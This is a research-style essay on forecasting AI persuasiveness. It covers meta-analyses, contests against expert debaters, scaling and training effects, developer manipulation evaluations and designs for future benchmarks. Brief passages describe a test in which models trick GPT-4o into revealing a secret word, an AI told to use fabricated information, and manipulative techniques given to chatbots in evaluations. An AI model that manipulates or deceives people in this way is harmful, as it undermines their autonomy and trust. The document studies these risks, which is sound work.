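There are also good reasons to think large effects are still to come. Most of the models that beat expert humans date from 2025 and 2026, so campaigns have had little time to learn how to use them. Uptake also matters much less when people start the conversation themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and someone who asks an assistant which candidate would lower their taxes has already given it the attention a campaign would have to buy.

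People still rarely ask chatbots about elections. In the last week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation in about 0.01 percent, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. Politics and social issues more broadly came up in 5.75 percent. Even at 0.51 percent, a service with 100 million conversations a week would have about half a million on elections or voting. Velez and colleagues suggest that the people who ask are probably the most politically engaged, whose opinions are hardest to change.

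The absence of visible influence is therefore good evidence that AI has not yet moved large numbers of voters by several points, but it is poor evidence that AI argues no better than people do. AI's reach could also change faster than its skill. If one voter in ten discussed an election with a chatbot that argued for one side, the same 10-point effect would shift the whole electorate by one point, more than ten times the figure for the Facebook advertisement, even if the model did not improve.

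## Whether past parity says anything about superhuman persuasion

In December 2025, Hölbling and colleagues reported no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Six months later, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that newer models had out-persuaded every group of humans they tested in text conversation. The earlier average was therefore not a reliable sign that AI would stay level with humans.

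AI had probably overtaken the experts before the average appeared. The conversations in the two studies with debaters took place a median of ten months before the follow-up survey of September 2026, so the typical conversation dates to about November 2025. The average was therefore a poor guide to what AI could already do, let alone to what it would do next.

### What the average left out

Delay was part of the problem. The search for papers ended on 22 May 2025, and the oldest data, on propaganda, dated from December 2021. Experiments take time to run and write up, and the synthesis takes months more. Developers release stronger models several times a year, so many of the models in a meta-analysis are obsolete by the time it is published.

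The pool also mixed several generations of models, and an average can hide rapid progress. Suppose the five effects for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had each been a human lead of 0.10, the four for GPT-4 a tie, and the three for Claude an AI lead of 0.25. With equal weights, the average would be 0.02, the same as the meta-analysis found. The real effects did not follow this pattern, but readers could not tell that from the average alone.

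Most of the humans in the pooled studies were not expert persuaders, so AI's tie with them was weak evidence about how it would compare with experts. If anything, the tie suggested that experts would win, because elite debaters in later contests moved people 3.6 percentage points (pp) further than random laypeople did. But AI beat the laypeople by 8.2 pp in those contests. Models had probably improved a great deal in a short time, and the earlier experiments had probably drawn out less than the models could do.

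Finally, the pooled average does not set an upper limit on AI's lead over humans. Even among new studies like those in the pool, about one in ten should have a true AI lead at least as large as the one over elite debaters.

### Updating on a tie

Bayes' theorem shows how much a finding of parity should change a forecast. Suppose that in early 2025 someone gave a 30 percent chance to the hypothesis that later AI systems would beat expert persuaders. To update on the meta-analysis, this person also needs to estimate the probability of finding parity if the hypothesis is true and if it is false.

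Parity was likely in both cases. If AI was on its way past the experts, it had to pass through the range of ordinary people first, and studies from that stage would tend to find a tie. If AI was going to stall at about human level, studies would find a tie as well. Reasonable guesses are 0.80 and 0.95. The first is lower because an AI that was improving quickly might already have pulled ahead of survey workers. The updated probability is

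(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.24 / 0.905 ≈ 0.27

The finding of parity lowers the forecast from 30 percent to about 27 percent. The forecast would fall to 10 percent only if parity were almost four times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true, and it is hard to see why it would be.

Even the direction of the update depends on the assumption, built into the 0.95 figure, that an AI that never beats experts would at least match ordinary people. A few years earlier, many people might have expected such an AI to stay well below that level. If its probability of reaching parity was only 0.50, the same finding would raise the forecast from 30 percent to 41 percent, because reaching human level would rule out many of the ways AI could have failed.

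### One task, many models

Parity would be much stronger evidence against superhuman persuasion if it persisted on one fixed task while models improved. Suppose that flat results across five successive models had a 20 percent chance of occurring if later systems were going to beat experts, and a 70 percent chance if they were not. Seeing those results would then lower a 30 percent forecast that later systems will beat experts to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.49), or about 11 percent.

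The closest thing to such a test compared models of different sizes. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 language models write short arguments about ten American policy issues and tested the arguments on 25,982 US adults. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The largest were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, leading commercial models of early 2024, which the researchers assumed to have at least 300 billion.

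A message from a model of average size moved attitudes by 5.8 points. Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains from added size shrank quickly. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as the two commercial models, and no model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those written by human researchers.

Small models were probably less persuasive because they often failed to write a coherent message on the right side of the right issue. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for this, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The two commercial models already had perfect scores on this measure, so they could not improve on it. The best-fitting curve implied that a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion. A curve that fitted less well implied a gain of perhaps 5 points.

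This result correctly suggested, as far as anyone knows, that bigger models would gain little persuasiveness in short messages, but it was a poor guide to conversation. The researchers limited their conclusion to single messages and warned that dialogue, or training aimed at persuasion, might raise the limit on how persuasive models can be.

In the contests with experts, AI persuasiveness may also have levelled off, but above human level. The AI's average effect was 13.9 points in the first two studies, which took place too early to include the newest models, and 12.9 points across all three studies of policy attitudes. The newer models in the third study therefore do not seem to have done better on average. This is only a hint, because the participants differed between studies and Hackenburg and colleagues describe one of the newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, as consistently the best. A flat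 trend and parity with humans are still separate findings, because AI can stop improving at a task after it has overtaken people.

OpenAI also ran the same test on successive models. Its *o3 mini system card*, the safety report for a model released in early 2025, describes how evaluators rated human and AI replies to posts from the forum r/ChangeMyView. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored at about the 80th to 90th percentile of the human replies, and OpenAI saw no "clear superhuman performance". This is weak evidence of a plateau, because the three models came out within a year of each other and o3-mini was small and cheap. Ratings also poorly predict whether a message changes minds, and a percentile has little room to rise above 90.

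Another test in the same document did show improvement. Each model had to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word, and o3-mini succeeded 73 percent of the time, more than any other model tested. OpenAI says success at this game seems to correlate with a model's intelligence. The target was another model, so the result may not carry over to people.

A longer series of such tests would have been useful, but OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, before the debaters lost to AI later that year. By April, its recent models had reached the "medium" level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* left the risk to other measures, such as restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse. Those measures may limit harm, but they don't track how persuasive each new model is.

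### The drift in the cumulative average

When Hölbling and colleagues added studies in date order, the average moved from a slight human lead to about zero. This shift could reflect a change of format rather than better models, because later experiments also used more conversation.

The table separates the two, using the values that the regression in the meta-analysis implies for each paper.

| Format | Older models | Newer models |
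|---|---|---|
| Single message | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5: 0.02 | GPT-4: −0.05 |
| Conversation | GPT-4: 0.22 | Claude: −0.03 |

Within each format, the newer models did worse. The quiz result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably miscoded, but a corrected value of 0.38 would raise Claude's average only to about 0.12, still below GPT-4's. The rise in the cumulative average is therefore not evidence that models were getting more persuasive. The table doesn't show that they were getting less persuasive either, because the human comparators also differed.

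It is less certain whether conversation itself could have caused the rise. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues), which reports much larger experiments, found that conversation was clearly more persuasive than a static message. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved attitudes by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points further. For GPT-4.5 the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. However, switching to conversation raises the AI-human difference only if it helps the AI more than the human.

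A cumulative average would also be slow to reflect a real breakthrough, because each new result is averaged with all the old ones. If the AI's lead over elite debaters, about 0.17, were added to the pool as a thirteenth effect with the same weight as the others, the average would rise only from 0.02 to 0.03.

### Size, training and instructions

Experiments that change one thing at a time show more clearly where persuasiveness comes from. In *The levers of political persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The table shows how much each change added to the AI's effect. Compute is the amount of calculation used in a model's initial training.

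| Change | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the compute | 1.6 |
| A hundred times the compute | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Extra training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 |
| Extra training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instruction to supply information instead of a plain instruction | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about equal in size but differed in OpenAI's later training. Seven months of that work increased persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in compute would, according to the researchers' curve. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger. Among commercial models in general, the relationship between compute and persuasion was not distinguishable from zero (0.3 points per tenfold increase, with an interval from −1.2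 to 1.9).

Scale therefore looks like a slow route to superhuman persuasion. If, for illustration, the largest training runs grew fivefold each year, scale alone would add about 1.1 points a year and take about four years to match the AI's lead over elite debaters. Later training can produce a similar gain in months, and its effects are harder to predict because companies seldom publish what they did. So a tie between humans and one version of a model is poor evidence of how the next version will compare with humans, even if the model gets no bigger.

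The experiments had no human persuaders, so they show gains for AI rather than a lead over people. But human skill presumably changes slowly, so most of any gain for AI would also add to the AI-human difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues also forecast from their results that AI could surpass even elite human persuaders, because models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and AI can produce such claims almost instantly. Some of the same researchers ran the contests with debaters, so they may already have had that test in mind. Still, they got the direction right by asking what makes conversation persuasive and whether AI can do more of it, which the average of past comparisons couldn't show.

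### Reasons to expect a ceiling

Even if models keep improving, there may be a limit to how much people will change their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues cite theories by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier, Dan Sperber and others that people check what they hear against what they already believe and judge whether the speaker deserves trust. On this view, a persuader who has already made the best available case gains little by being cleverer.

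Research on political campaigns provides some support for the view that superhuman AI would persuade little better than humans do. Hackenburg and colleagues point to 59 experiments in which political advertisements had small effects whatever the message, sender or audience. If the sender makes so little difference, a superhuman one should do little better than a good human one. They also note that existing attitudes and limited attention have long made lasting changes of opinion difficult, and that AI doesn't obviously overcome either. But advertisements are short and can't answer objections, and both AI and humans had much larger immediate effects in conversation.

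If AI wins by supplying more information, reading speed also limits how persuasive it can become. In the contests, persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each additional claim added less than the one before. Slowing the AI down cut its claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation and reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. To gain another 4.2 points by adding claims, it would need about 114 of them. At its usual number of words per claim, that is nearly 6,000 words in a 14-minute conversation. Reading them would take about 420 words a minute, which is faster than most adults read. A better model could choose its claims more carefully or state them more briefly, but it couldn't become much more persuasive by sending more text.

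A limit on how far people can be persuaded would not restore parity between AI and humans, however. In the contests, AI moved people several points further than any group of humans did, so the humans were below the limit even if the AI was already near it. The limit matters mainly for the most extreme forecasts, in which AI can talk almost anyone into almost anything.

### What the experiments leave out

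Tests may also underestimate the limit because they seldom draw out everything a model can do, a problem researchers call under-elicitation. Neither commercial model in the single-message experiment was known to have been trained for persuasion, and Hackenburg and colleagues describe the gain from their own persuasion training as a lower bound.

They also predicted that combining the best model, instructions, training and personal information would produce an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in an average condition. Among people who initially disagreed, the predicted effect was 26.1 points. These estimates are for models available by spring 2025. The later contests with experts gave every model the same instruction to supply information, although GPT-5 did far worse with such an instruction in another team's experiments. Instructions suited to each model might have given the AI a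 larger lead.

Most experiments also consist of one conversation between strangers. Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships, shaping what people want and changing what a whole group takes for granted. In a relationship that lasts years, a persuader can wait for a good moment, learn which arguments fail and earn trust by being useful. Whether AI would do this better than a human friend or adviser is unknown.

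Deception is harder to study because ethics boards require informed consent and protection from harm. Researchers can't normally have an AI impersonate someone's relative, invent an emergency or threaten to reveal a secret, but criminals can. The most harmful techniques are therefore the least tested in experiments.

The nearest legitimate test gives little support to the idea that lying makes a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and its effect was 0.7 points smaller than with the ordinary instruction to supply information, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the instruction barely changed how much the model deceived people. Giving false statistics about a policy is also very different from claiming a false identity.

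The evidence for a ceiling on persuasion is strongest in the setting researchers have studied most, where a stranger argues about policy for a few minutes. In that setting, larger models are modestly more persuasive, and adding more text will eventually stop helping. There is too little evidence to say where a ceiling would be for long relationships or serious deception, and human con artists already get some people to act against their own interests without AI.

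### Altman's forecast

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted on X that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" well before superhuman general intelligence. He did not define either term. The table compares his forecast with the four meanings of "superhuman" introduced at the start.

| Meaning of "superhuman" | Results from 2026 | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the average person | Met in text conversation | Speech, and people the listener already trusts |
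| Better than trained professionals at their own task | Partly met: AI raised more money than canvassers, but by text and in small sums | Face-to-face fundraising, sales, negotiation |
| Better than every human tested | Met for typed conversations about policy | Exceptional persuaders outside the sample |
| Able to make almost anyone act against their own interest | Not met | Costly actions, long relationships, serious deception |

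The second meaning is the hardest to judge because the experiments tested professionals in a medium that suits AI. Debaters and canvassers are trained persuaders, but debaters normally speak to judges and canvassers normally meet people in person. The experiments are therefore a fair test of who should write a campaign's text messages, but not of who should canvass in person.

The results so far suggest that AI is not superhuman in the fourth sense, which is being able to get almost everyone to do something harmful to themselves. The AI failed to persuade most opponents of a policy even when agreeing required no sacrifice, and getting people to act against their own interests is far harder.

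Altman also predicted that superhuman persuasion would come "well before" superhuman general intelligence. By most definitions, superhuman general intelligence would mean outperforming the best people at nearly all intellectual work, and AI had not done that when it beat the debaters. So superhuman persuasion, in its narrower senses, did come first, at least in text. It is too early to say whether it came well before.

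Two months after the post, Altman's company, OpenAI, set a much stricter standard by reserving the word "superhuman" for the fourth meaning. The 2026 experiments did not test even the level below it, because they measured individual conversations rather than influence over a country. By OpenAI's definition, Altman's forecast has not yet come true.

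## How to gather better evidence for forecasts

Forecasters of AI persuasion need to know how fast models are improving at one fixed task and how results on that task carry over to ordinary life, but the pooled averages show neither. Linch thinks AI's persuasive abilities are much less well understood than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics. One reason is that a persuasion test needs hundreds or thousands of participants and, for a comparison with humans, skilled persuaders online at the same time. AI companies have new models before anyone else, so their tests could provide the earliest evidence.

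### How developers test persuasion now

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 and published its criteria for tracking a capability. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. A campaign that shifts opinion over months gives opponents time to respond, but the harm could still be hard to remedy because a country can't easily rerun an election.

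The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI did not even make persuasion a "research category", the framework's class for risks that need more study. This is a strong objection for forecasting, because OpenAI promised to work on rigorous tests for research categories and to publish summaries where feasible. That would have provided evidence even if the danger turned out to be small.

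Regulation has since brought the subject back. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three but says its approach to manipulation is still at an early stage. It argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence against influence operations than testing before release. However, monitoring can't provide a warning before the model is released.

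Google tests for manipulation before release. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an exploratory threshold for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, resulting in severe harm. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 participants. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured changes in belief and whether people would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both did better than the flashcards on most measures, with no significant difference between the two models.

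This test improves on most academic experiments by giving successive models the same task and measuring behaviour. But it compares AI with flashcards rather than human persuaders, so it can't measure the AI-human difference. It also seems too small to show that progress has stopped. The chatbot condition had 421 people. Even with that many people per model, the gap between models would have to be at least 0.19 standard deviations for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. That is larger than the AI's lead over elite debaters. For a yes-or-no choice where half of people say yes, the gap would have to be about 10 percentage points.

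Other developers' tests are harder to compare. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities the company assesses. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, instead measured whether models agree to argue for causes such as radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost always refused, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Refusals matter for forecasts of harm, but a model that complies may not be persuasive.

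Hackenburg and colleagues ran contests between AI models and expert humans, with support from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their design is the best starting point for a repeated test because they tested models from four companies against the same people.

### One task for every new model

A repeated benchmark would test every major new model soon after its release against the same group of human persuaders, using the same policy issues, attitude questions and neutral chat. This would fix the worst weakness of existing evidence on trends, which is that newer models were usually tested on different tasks and against different humans than older ones.

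Persuasion experiments should keep a human comparison group even after AI has outperformed it. The second experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* left humans out because earlier models had already done better than the human video. That saved money, but without a human group, researchers can't tell whether a larger effect for the next model comes from a better model or from participants who are easier to persuade.

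Keeping the same human persuaders also keeps luck in recruitment from affecting the trend, because an unusually strong group would be equally strong each time. But the humans may improve with practice. To check for this, the researchers could also retest one old AI model every time. It should be an open model whose files they can store, since companies change and retire their commercial models. If the humans did better relative to the old model than before, they probably improved. If both persuaded participants more than before, the participants probably became easier to persuade.

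The instructions given to models need similar care because their effects vary by model. In the first experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks*, GPT-4.1 shifted support by 17.1 percentage points with a plain instruction to persuade and by 12.7 with an instruction to use information, while the other three models did slightly better with the second instruction. A ranking based on one prompt would therefore partly reflect how well that prompt suited each model. Researchers would do better to test every model with the same fixed prompt to measure the trend, and also with the best of several prompts from a pilot to estimate what a determined user could achieve. They should also keep some issues secret so that developers can't train models on them.

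### Enough people and enough persuaders

The number of people needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a given difference is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

The SD here is the residual standard deviation, the spread in final attitudes after adjusting for people's first ratings. With an SD of 15 points and a true difference of 2 percentage points, n is 2 × 7.85 × 225 / 4, or about 880.

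This formula assumes that every conversation is independent. In practice, a few dozen humans hold all the conversations on the human side, and some of them are better than others. If their true persuasiveness has a standard deviation of s and there are k of them, the requirement becomes

n = 2 × SD² / [(difference / 2.80)² − s² / k]

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated s at about 0.7 points, but their data could not rule out a value of 2 points among the debaters. The table shows how many people are needed in each group to detect a difference of 2 percentage points.

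| Human persuaders | If s is 0.7 points | If s is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 890 | 960 |
| 56 | 900 | 1,030 |
| 20 | 930 | 1,450 |
| 10 | 980 | 4,110 |
| 7 | 1,020 | No number is enough |

With seven persuaders and a spread of 2 points among them, chance differences in who took part would outweigh the difference being measured, however many conversations each persuader held. Money for a larger study is therefore often better spent on more persuaders than on more conversations. The 1,030 conversations held by the 56 debaters were about enough.

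Measuring a *change* in the AI's lead takes more data, because the old and new estimates both contain error. Detecting a change of 2 pp between two rounds would take about 1,770 people per group in each round. Running several rounds is more efficient. Five rounds at six-month intervals, with 880 people per group, could detect a steady rise of about 1.3 pp a year if the same persuaders took part throughout. At 14 minutes per conversation, each round would take about 200 hours of persuaders' time. At the debaters' rate of £30 an hour, that would cost about £6,000 per round before prizes and waiting time.

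### A meta-analysis that stays current

A benchmark covers only one task, so forecasters would still need a summary of the evidence on other tasks. Taherinezhad and colleagues cite estimates that a systematic review often takes more than a thousand hours of work and can last more than a year. A "living" meta-analysis adds each new experiment as it appears. Their automated system is an early prototype, and its errors show that people still need to check what is added to the analysis.

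Collecting individual participant data, with one row per person instead of one effect size per experiment, would help even more. Analysts could then adjust for first ratings the same way in every experiment and keep results in percentage points when experiments share a scale. They would not have to exclude papers for omitting a statistic, as Hölbling and colleagues did with four. They could also account for people who talked to the same persuader and avoid counting one experiment twice. Hackenburg and colleagues have published the data needed to reproduce their results, so this does not require access to transcripts.

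For each experiment, the meta-analysis should record who the human persuaders were, when the AI model came out, whether people read a message or had a conversation, and whether they knew an AI was involved. But recording these features won't separate their effects if they always occur together, which was the problem with the 2025 regression. The analysis should rely first on experiments that randomly varied one feature. For example, the contests that compared the same AI models with both laypeople and debaters are a far better guide to how much the choice of human persuader matters than the gap between two unrelated papers.

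Coding study features matters more than adding studies. If the pool grew from 12 effects to 30 with the same scatter, the prediction interval would still extend about 0.23 standard deviations either side of the average. If the coded features also explained half of the variance in true effects, the interval for a new study with known features would extend about 0.16 standard deviations either side. On a scale with a standard deviation of 27 points, the distance would fall from about 6 points to 4.

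Researchers running a living meta-analysis could also reduce publication bias by tracking preregistered experiments and asking for the results if no paper appears. They would still miss companies' internal tests unless the companies registered those too.

### Repetition, rivals and the choice to talk

Most experiments give people one conversation with one persuader. Real campaigns differ in how often they reach people, who answers back and whether anyone listens, and researchers can randomize each of these.

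Repeated conversations could build on what remains of an earlier effect or merely restore what has faded. Suppose a conversation moves people by 10 percentage points and 40 percent of the effect remains a month later. After the third monthly conversation, the effect would be 15.6 points (10 + 4 + 1.6) if the effects add up, but still 10 if each conversation only restores the original effect. A study could detect that 5.6-point gap with about 110 people per group, plus extra to allow for dropouts.

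To study competition, researchers could have each participant hear both sides of an issue, with an AI or a human randomly assigned to argue each side. If the effects added up, an AI on one side and elite debaters on the other would leave a net shift of about 4.6 percentage points in the AI's favour, and two equally persuasive AIs would cancel out. The first argument might also make people resist the second, so the order should vary. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides have the best models, influence may pass to the companies that decide which positions those models will argue for. An experiment could simulate this by having the model refuse to help one side.

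To study persuasion when people are free to ignore a message, researchers should randomly assign invitations from an AI or a human and count everyone they invited, including those who didn't reply. Measuring the shift in opinion this way takes very large samples because so few people reply, but measuring only the reply rate takes far fewer people. If 1 percent of people reply to an AI, about 5,600 invitations per group would be enough to detect a reply rate of 1.6 percent for humans, which is roughly the ratio at which the debaters' greater reach would cancel out the AI's lead. This experiment is probably the best value of all those proposed here.

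Tests of behaviour should involve people's own money or a recurring commitment, and give them a few days to reconsider. They should also include a follow-up after several months, planned from the start. If people dropped out at the same rate as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, a new study would need to start with about 2,300 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the same 1.5 pp lead. It would need more if attitudes drift and the residual spread grows.

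### Forecasts registered before the results

Researchers can find out whose forecasts to trust only if forecasters commit to probabilities before the results are known. Altman's prediction of superhuman persuasion gave no probability or date. The 12 experts whom Chen and colleagues consulted gave numerical estimates of how much of an advertisement's effect survives outside the laboratory, but no scheduled experiment would have tested them.

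A benchmark repeated every few months would give forecasters regular results to predict. Before each round, they could state the probability that the AI's lead over the human panel will exceed some value, and a scoring rule such as the Brier score could then measure their accuracy. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 30 percent scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. A useful forecaster should also beat the simple rule of assuming that the next lead will equal the last one.

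The table gives two sample questions about settings that the existing contests did not cover.

| | Laboratory contest | Real-world influence |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will AI move attitudes at least 2 pp further than expert humans in spoken conversation? | Will AI texters raise turnout in a public election at least 0.5 pp more than human texters? |
| Minimum design | Preregistered and randomised; 1,000 people per group; 50 humans with five years of paid persuasion or international debating experience | Preregistered and randomised; 160,000 registered voters per group |
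| Outcome | Change on a 0-to-100 attitude scale, measured straight after the conversation | Official turnout among everyone approached, including those who did not reply |
| Yes | The first qualifying study published by the end of 2028 finds a lead of at least 2 pp, with a 95% interval above zero | The first qualifying study published by the end of 2028 finds a lead of at least 0.5 pp, with a 95% interval above zero |
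| No | The first qualifying study finds anything else | The first qualifying study finds anything else |
| Void | No qualifying study appears in time | No qualifying study appears in time |

Using the first qualifying study stops anyone from choosing a favourable one later. Voiding the question when no study appears keeps a lack of research from counting as a "no". The second question uses turnout because official records show who voted but not which way they voted.

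The first question is open. The answer to the second is probably "no" unless many more people start replying. At the 1.7 percent reply rate that one campaign reported, AI would have to raise turnout among those who replied by about 29 percentage points more than humans did. A "yes" would therefore suggest that AI's reach had grown, perhaps more than its skill.

A forecasting question could instead ask whether Google will announce that a model has reached the company's manipulation threshold. That would be easy to resolve, but the threshold uses the word "substantially" without defining it numerically, and Google itself decides whether a model has reached it. Forecasters would therefore be partly predicting how Google interprets its own rules.

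### Consent, harm and data that could train persuaders

Some of the most useful experiments would be unethical. People who consent to a persuasion study know that someone may try to influence them, and the data exclude anyone who refuses. The covert experiment on Reddit avoided both problems by deceiving people who had not consented to take part. A better compromise is to recruit a panel of people who agree in advance to undisclosed persuasion on harmless topics, then explain the study fully afterwards and let them withdraw their data. This would still exclude people who never join panels, and researchers could not test the most harmful techniques.

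Long follow-ups also pose an ethical problem, because AI persuaders sometimes make false claims. Researchers who correct these claims right after the conversation can no longer measure how long the full effect lasts, but waiting ten months leaves participants misinformed. Having software check each claim before participants see it could reduce the harm, but researchers would then learn less about models that mislead people.

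Independent review helps with such decisions. Google submitted its study to an ethics committee inside Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. The committee included members from universities. Hackenburg and colleagues needed approval from a committee at Oxford and from the AI Security Institute's board. A committee can limit the risk to participants, but it has less power over what others later do with the results.

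Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example conversations, because the institute's policy forbids sharing transcripts with third parties. Sharing them can be dangerous, since they often contain personal information and a developer could use thousands of them, each labelled with how much it changed someone's mind, to train a more persuasive model. Extra training for persuasion has already made open models more persuasive, so the second risk is realistic. But the policy also prevents outsiders from checking how the software counted factual claims, which is central to the explanation of why AI was more persuasive than humans.

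One solution is a secure system where approved researchers can analyze the transcripts but export only summary numbers. The living meta-analysis could be done without the transcripts, because it mainly requires ratings, group assignments and design details.

A public benchmark carries a similar risk, because a ranking of the most persuasive models would also help propagandists choose which one to use. The organisers could publish the overall trend immediately and hold back the scores of individual models for several months. Forecasters would lose some detail, but they could still see how fast AI's lead over humans was growing.
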